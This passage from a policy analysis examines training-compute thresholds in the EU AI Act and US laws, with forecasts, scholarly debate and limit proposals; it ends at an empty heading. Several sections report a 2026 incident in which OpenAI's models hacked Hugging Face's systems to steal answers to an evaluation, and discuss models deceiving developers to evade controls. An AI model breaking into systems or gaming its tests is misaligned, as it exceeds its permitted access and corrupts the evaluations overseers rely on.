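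The presumption shifts the burden of proof to providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, who can avoid the duties only by showing that their models pose no systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Commission has to show that a model poses such a risk.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The second deadline will often come first, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts and can work out 6ND months before the run ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. These arguments have to concern what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary from Technology's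 Legal Edge. If the Commission rejects them, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk.

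The Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. In Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the legislators call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and attribute systemic risk to particularly high capabilities. They do not name anything that a model becomes able to do at 10^25 FLOP or estimate how often models above that threshold are dangerous, so an engineer reading the recital cannot check how well the number represents capabilities or risk.

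The same recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model, but the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, and much of the later dispute comes from this mismatch.

### The models it was meant to catch

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, published in 2021 before ChatGPT, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the threshold in December 2023, at the end of their negotiations. The Commission explained at the time that the threshold covered the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. In Epoch AI's data, which Kumar and Manning use, the largest model of 2023 was Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. The Commission repeated its explanation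 in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

These explanations suggest that the negotiators picked a round number just below the compute used to train the leading models of the day. The explanations do not mention any evidence that models become dangerous at about that scale. The computer scientist Sara Hooker complained soon afterwards, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), that no government had explained why its threshold was not higher or lower.

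### What the Commission counts

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that shows "significant generality" and performs many distinct tasks competently. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how it would apply this definition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

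The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks that make a model general, so it turned to compute again. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in a single figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as one if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

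The 10^23 figure comes from another recital, in which the legislators described models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The Commission took 10^23 FLOP as the typical training compute for a model of that size. By the 6ND formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb from Hoffmann's team, it would need only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 800 times less. The Commission's figure therefore depends on a commercial practice of the mid-2020s, when companies trained small models on enormous amounts of text to make them good but still cheap to run.

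Engineering evidence did change this number, though the evidence concerned who trains models of a given size rather than what those models can do. The Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP in its April 2025 consultation draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission then found that its reference examples below 10^23 FLOP were research projects by universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, and raised the figure to 10^23.

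The Commission follows Recital 111 in counting the compute for everything developers do before deployment to enhance a model's capabilities, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. A forward pass therefore counts if a developer trains the model on its output, but not if it answers a customer's question. Technology's Legal Edge explains that a small model made from a larger one still counts as general-purpose if the larger model met the test.

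Companies often modify models that others have trained. Under the Commission's rule, such a company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

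| Training compute | Legal effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose | 2025 guidelines |
| More than a third of the original model's total | The company that modified the model becomes a provider | 2025 guidelines |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk | Article 51 |

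Under the one-third rule, a company that modified Llama 3.1 405B would have to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. Reasoning training can change a model a great deal with less than a third of the original compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's reasoning training took only about a fifth of the compute that DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model. If another company had done this training on DeepSeek's model, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

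### A first filter or a poor measure

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, defend compute thresholds as a way to decide which models regulators should look at. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. But regulators have to choose early and cheaply, and a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Better measures come later, because nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, and a company learns how many users the model has only after releasing it.

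They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to dodge. A developer that cuts its training compute to stay under the line will usually end up with a less capable and less risky model. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. And because compute costs money, a threshold spares small companies and universities. They think that once a model crosses the threshold, regulators should require notification and testing, and use the results to decide which safeguards the developer needs. They considered the AI Act mostly consistent with this approach.

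Hooker thinks the relation between compute and risk is too unstable even for sorting models. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, more than 22 times as many. The gap in compute is smaller. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as Llama 3 8B. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to cleaner data and better training methods, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

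She makes two further objections. The first is that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. The second is that the harms that have been shown to grow with size, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, already appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that high therefore guards against future dangers that governments have not named, and she wants them to do so. She also warned that a loosely defined count would encourage companies to manipulate it. The Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this by specifying what to include.

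Heim and Koessler answer the first complaint by arguing that algorithms improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. That argument looked safer in 2024 than it does now. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because later training usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. They also thought that scaling laws gave no basis for counting later training. Within months OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reasoning training and longer answers. The legislators had chosen a better rule on this point by counting all training before deployment.

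Hooker's objection applies more strongly to some uses of a threshold than to others. If a regulator uses compute only to pick models for testing, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to submit a notification and complete some evaluations. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, and under the Act only designation can correct it. The Act also uses the threshold as more than a filter, because a provider above it must meet the full set of duties unless it can persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

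Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to catch a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics, such as capability tests or the number of users. Both sides therefore accept that 10^25 cannot stay the only test indefinitely, but they disagree about whether compute should be the first one.

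### How many models cross the line

In April 2025 Epoch AI's data listed about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP, according to Kumar and Manning. They forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and expect the number of new ones to grow every year. They projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for public release. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

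The number of models with legal duties may differ from the forecast. Some developers will release models only outside the EU, and models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. However, companies that modify existing models could add to the total, and the database leaves out less prominent models.

Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The first in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Raising the EU's threshold tenfold would therefore only delay the increase by a few years. Epoch concluded that regulators who use a compute threshold will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one, so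 DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. A regulator who counted each version separately would get a higher total.

Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This threshold is closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on rivals' training runs, and many companies keep secret how much compute they use. A model could also drop out of the class without becoming any safer, because another developer had trained one with more compute.

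### Compute that creates no duty

The Act attaches no obligation to inference compute, although a model can answer much better when it has more of it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU's threshold with American and British approaches and finds that none of them covers inference. In his example, a model that answers in a single pass would need 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a certain capability, while a system that reasons at length or tries many answers might reach it with 10^24 FLOP of training, a tenth of the EU threshold. These numbers are not measurements, but they illustrate a real gap. Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen.

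The Commission has some room to deal with this, since it can consider a model's autonomy and access to tools when deciding on a designation, and can test what the finished model does. But it would first have to find such a model, because a training run below 10^25 FLOP doesn't automatically prompt the provider to notify anyone.

Models that companies keep for their own use can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. A compute count is useful for such models because it does not depend on a public release, which supports Heim and Koessler's case for a measure that works before deployment.

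### The dispute over raising the number

Legislators expected 10^25 to go out of date. Recital 111 calls it an "initial threshold", and Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which it adopts alone. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

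The law gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but the two can justify opposite changes. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model of December 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator who thinks the models of 2023 were dangerous enough to need supervision should therefore lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware, by contrast, lets more companies cross it. At the rate Meta got from its H100 chips, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly $8 million at the price of $1.14 an hour calculated earlier, excluding electricity and buildings. A regulator who wants to supervise only the leading developers should therefore raise the threshold. The instruction to follow the state of the art and Recital 111's definition of high-impact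 capabilities both support raising it.

Heim and Koessler add that experience may show that models above the threshold are less risky than legislators feared, which would also justify raising it. They also note that the right level depends on how well society can withstand misuse. A FLOP count does not measure any of these factors.

Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI policy for the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. His article *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

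The simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, did not raise the threshold. The industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the package a missed chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). The Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category from models with systemic risk, and bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to Articles 51 or 52 or Annex XIII. The regulation amends the article on delegated acts but keeps the Commission's power to change the threshold. The Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated as of 27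 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations.

The Commission's plans are less clear. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but gave low priority to the criteria for designating models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). This combination is awkward because designation is the Act's main way to cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold. By April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). It does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by early December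 2026.

The EU has recognised that its compute threshold is becoming a less accurate proxy for systemic risk. It has had a procedure for correcting the threshold since the Act entered into force, but has not yet used it. The people who could change the rule have seen engineers' measurements of algorithmic progress and forecasters' counts of models. The revision is held up partly because these findings do not show whether the law should apply to the most advanced models at any given time or to all models above a fixed level of danger.

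The duties tied to the threshold have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model's parameters and source code, including every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can order the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report suspected breaches through a complaints channel (2026) the Commission announced on 31 July.

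It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. The Commission appears to have published neither such a decision nor the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires.

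## United States law: a line at 10^26 operations

American lawmakers have mostly set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Joe Biden's administration introduced it in an executive order in October 2023. It has since appeared in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, an export rule that the next administration withdrew, and the laws of three states. The number stayed the same throughout, but lawmakers kept changing the consequences of crossing it and the second test that accompanied it, which was usually set in dollars.

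| Measure | Compute line | Test beside it | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 | Parameters not public | Licence to export the parameters | Withdrawn May 2025 |
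| SB 53, California (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Published reports and safety framework, incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 | California's wording; at first, compute cost above $100 million | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted, amended March 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | 10^26 | California's wording | Safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |

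### The executive order and its lower line for biology

Executive Order 14110 concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping people without expertise to make biological weapons. The order left the Department of Commerce to set the technical criteria for identifying such models. Until it did, companies had to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The reports covered their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

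The order also covered computing clusters, with a line at 10^20 operations per second, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 data-centre chips of the early 2020s. A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days if it never stood idle. The government would therefore learn both who was training a very large model and who had the machines to do it.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins, the line was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general line. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the biological line and a hundredth of the general one. California's later law, SB 53, has no separate line for biology.

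The EU's negotiators set their threshold just below the leading models of the day. The Biden administration set its threshold above every model on the market, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a think tank commentary that finds no strong technical basis for the figure. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before the release of Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

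### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, based on average cloud prices at the start of training. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of the bill in an archive of AI legislation, it also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency.

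A developer above the line would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 would also have put obligations on companies that rent out computing power and on the auditors themselves.

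The bill's compute and cost tests would have diverged as chip rental prices fell. At the rate Meta got from its chips when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million at $1.44 an hour. Cloud companies charged more than that in 2024, so a model that met the compute test would usually have met the cost test too. Below $1.44, the cost test would have been harder to meet, and at half that price a model would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. Falling prices would therefore have raised the amount of compute needed for coverage, even though algorithmic progress meant a regulator would have had to lower it to keep covering equally capable models.

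Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. These are objections to using training compute as a proxy for risk, so they would apply equally to a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27. The executive order had partly addressed them by setting a lower threshold for biology.

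### Controlling exports

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, used 10^26 operations as a threshold for export controls. A company needed a licence to send the parameters of a model trained with more than that to most countries. Models with published parameters were exempt, since anyone could already download them. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, so the effective limit would have risen as open models improved.

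The rule used compute as a proxy for a model's strategic value. The department wanted to keep the most advanced models from rival states, whether or not those models were likely to cause accidents. By the same logic, the licensing requirement did not cover a dangerous model if its parameters were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

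### SB 53 and its two tiers

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to study how the state should govern advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They advise lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold, and to be ready to replace the metric as well as the cutoff.

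Their introduction defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general models that developers can adapt to many uses, and gives eight examples from March 2025. These include Grok-3, but also Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula it took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of 10^26. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reasoning training adds perhaps a fifth. Both models fall below even the EU's threshold.

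Three months after the report appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is a company that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A start-up that slightly modifies someone else's frontier model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer, whereas under the European Commission's guidelines a company that modifies a model can become a provider by using a third of the original compute.

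All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially change one, according to the National Law Review. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

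The legislature changed the revenue figure during the bill's passage but not the compute figure. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the figure was $500 million, and the committee described the companies above it as those that harness an extraordinary amount of compute and have high revenue. The revenue test measures how much money a company takes in, whereas SB 1047's price test measured the cost of training one model.

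SB 53 kept the line that Newsom had criticised but applied the strictest duties to fewer developers. He most likely accepted it because the duties are much lighter. Developers must explain how they deal with catastrophic risk, but the state does not prescribe what they do about it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. If the line is in the wrong place, a developer may have to file an unnecessary report on a harmless model. But a dangerous model below the line is still not covered, which was Newsom's original worry.

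California's legislature acknowledged in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had the same compute threshold, a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and a rule for distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation rule with California's language, which Illinois's SB 315 matches, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Of the three states' measures, only New York's original version dealt directly with capable models made cheaply from larger ones.

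The three laws have much the same purpose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common core. The details differ, such as the deadline for reporting an incident. According to CSIS, it is 72 hours in New York, while in California it depends on the incident's severity and is usually 15 days.

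A single definition is convenient for companies that operate in all three states. But because the states all use the same line, nobody can compare how 10^25 and 10^26 work in practice, and if 10^26 is a bad measure, all three laws have the same fault.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation OpenAI had set them. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead.

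The threshold that mattered was the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes in a commentary that none of these applied. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. LawAI thinks the breach may have met some of these conditions but is unsure about the rest.

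A company can be a large frontier developer and still have no duty to report an attack in which nobody gets hurt, so a lower compute line would not have made the law cover such an attack. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 line but defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

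OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Newsom had also commissioned recommendations from state agencies and outside experts, which he published on 18 November. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

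### Leading models below the line

The compute line itself came into question a few weeks later, on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

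If Anthropic counts compute as SB 53 does, those models are not "frontier models" in California, New York or Illinois, and Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases them. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. But a law that relies on voluntary reporting here has little effect of its own, and a competitor with equally efficient methods could stay below the line and publish nothing.

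The disclosure also weakens a common defence of compute thresholds, that a developer who stays under the line will end up with a worse model. Anthropic attributed most of the recent capability gains to better algorithms, but the same post calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs compute for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run, and SB 53 counts only the compute that went into the model.

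The disclosure of "fewer than 10^26" operations shows that these models fall below the existing threshold. But legislators can't tell from it whether a threshold of 10^25 would cover them, because the actual figure could be 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24.

### A federal line at 10^25

A federal law could replace the state definitions with its own. The main candidate in the House is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. An earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, used the same 10^26 figure as California. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws on frontier AI.

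According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic's draft would have independent evaluators check companies' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, and notes that evaluators would need no licence. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws.

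Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, and at the end of November David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his case. Sacks argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so the cutoff would be a hundred times too low and would catch developers of much less capable systems. He also argued that small companies would struggle to pay for compliance, while the largest could absorb the cost and gain an advantage.

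Amodei argues for legislation because of what AI may be able to do, including helping with biological attacks and escaping human control. On that view, the line should cover every model with such abilities, whoever trained it, and Anthropic's own disclosure is the best argument for lowering the line. Algorithmic progress also supports a lower line. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, a developer in December 2026 can match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who thought Biden's figure was right for the danger it was meant to address should now want a line below 10^25 FLOP.

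Sacks uses the threshold to estimate what kind of company would cross it. If the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $8 million, as calculated earlier, those for a run of 10^27 cost about $800 million. Many firms can afford $8 million, and more can afford such a run as chip prices fall, which strengthens his case for a higher threshold.

His comparison with 10^27 operations looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure. Some leading models may well take that many, but some of the most capable Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26. For those models, a line at 10^25 is too low by a factor of less than ten, and perhaps about right.

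The two sides have different worries, so they don't have to settle on one figure. A law could set the compute line at 10^25 and exempt companies below a certain revenue, as SB 53 does from its strictest duties. That would meet Sacks's objection but leave out a small company with a dangerous model. Anyone who takes that case seriously has to accept some burden on small companies, a tradeoff that arguing over 10^25 or 10^26 obscures.

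### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the few large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models. They would identify these companies by something like their total spending on AI research and development.

They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates. It may use a model internally for months before release, leave its parameters poorly protected, or run several models together, and regulators can learn little about this from the training compute of any one model. Reasoning models have made the problem worse because their gains come partly from inference. A spending test would also spare start-ups and researchers, and it would not need updating whenever engineers found a more efficient way to train.

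Events since then have helped their case for regulating companies rather than individual models. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal research model, so a rule tied to releases would have come too late. Regulating companies by size would also cover Anthropic's models below 10^26 operations. SB 53 goes some way in this direction with its revenue test and its reports on internal use, but neither applies until a company has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26.

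The objection to regulating only rich companies, which California's legislators wrote into SB 53 itself, is that a small company may one day build something dangerous. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for R1's base model used about $5.6 million of chip time at rental prices, excluding its earlier research. Distillation makes capable models even cheaper. If an inexpensive model can contain the knowledge needed for a catastrophe, a rule that applies only to rich companies won't cover it.

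A compute line at 10^26 would miss it as well. The reply is therefore an argument against both kinds of rule and for testing all models for dangerous abilities, regardless of size or owner, which is expensive. Spending is also an imperfect proxy. Companies can divide their research among affiliates, which is why SB 53 adds up the revenue of a whole group, and a large company can spend heavily on AI for recommending videos. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach seems better for duties about security, internal use and management, but it is less suited to deciding which model needs a biology test before release. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a regime would certainly cover.

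### California's review of the number

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing in August 2026. The department accepted public comments until 1 June, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

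Under the law's instructions to the department, the definition should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". SB 53 therefore uses training compute as a proxy for being among the most advanced models, and revenue as a proxy for being able to afford the paperwork. Neither SB 53 nor Biden's order names an ability that appears at 10^26 operations or gives the chance that a model above the line is dangerous, so an engineer would have no stated link between operations and danger to check.

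An engineer can check the narrower claim that frontier models take more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's disclosure shows that this claim is no longer reliable, so the department has a reason to recommend a change even if it takes no view on how dangerous the models are.

The department must also consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute is a simple measure that developers can estimate in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. They overestimated the compute used to train Claude, for example, until Anthropic corrected them. A capability test would be easier for outsiders to repeat, but nobody can run one before the model exists.

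Engineering research has had little visible effect on the American threshold, which has stayed at 10^26 operations for three years while methods improved roughly thirtyfold, at the rate assumed above. Research may have influenced what SB 53 counts, since the law explicitly includes reinforcement learning and Biden's order did not. Lawmakers made their changes to cost and revenue criteria in response to worries about start-ups.

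The department can only recommend a new figure, which the legislature would have to pass. If Congress adopts a federal definition, the department must also follow it as far as this fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal threshold of 10^25 operations could therefore lower California's threshold as well, if Congress left the state's law in force.

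## Proposals to limit AI development: by operations, by prediction loss, by share of compute

A developer that crosses a compute threshold in European or American law usually has to file reports or run tests, but it can go on training. A limit is a figure that developers must not cross. Researchers inside and outside the AI companies have begun to propose limits because they think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe.

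A limit needs a more accurate proxy for danger than a trigger does, because errors in a limit do more damage. If a trigger is too low, the developer of a harmless model loses some time to paperwork, but if a limit is too low, nobody gets the model. If a limit is too high, developers can build something dangerous without breaking a rule. A regulator can also correct for a rough trigger by testing the models above it, whereas a limit is meant to prevent those models from being built.

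MIRI proposes limiting the number of operations in a training run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes limits on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes reducing the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who could check | Main weakness |
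|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Operations in one training run | Inspectors who monitor chips | Better algorithms make small runs more powerful |
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss | An examiner with access to the model and a shared test set | Later training adds capability without changing the loss |
| Dean and Larsen | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | Auditors with access to the company's logs | Companies can mislabel research, or buy more chips |

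### Operations

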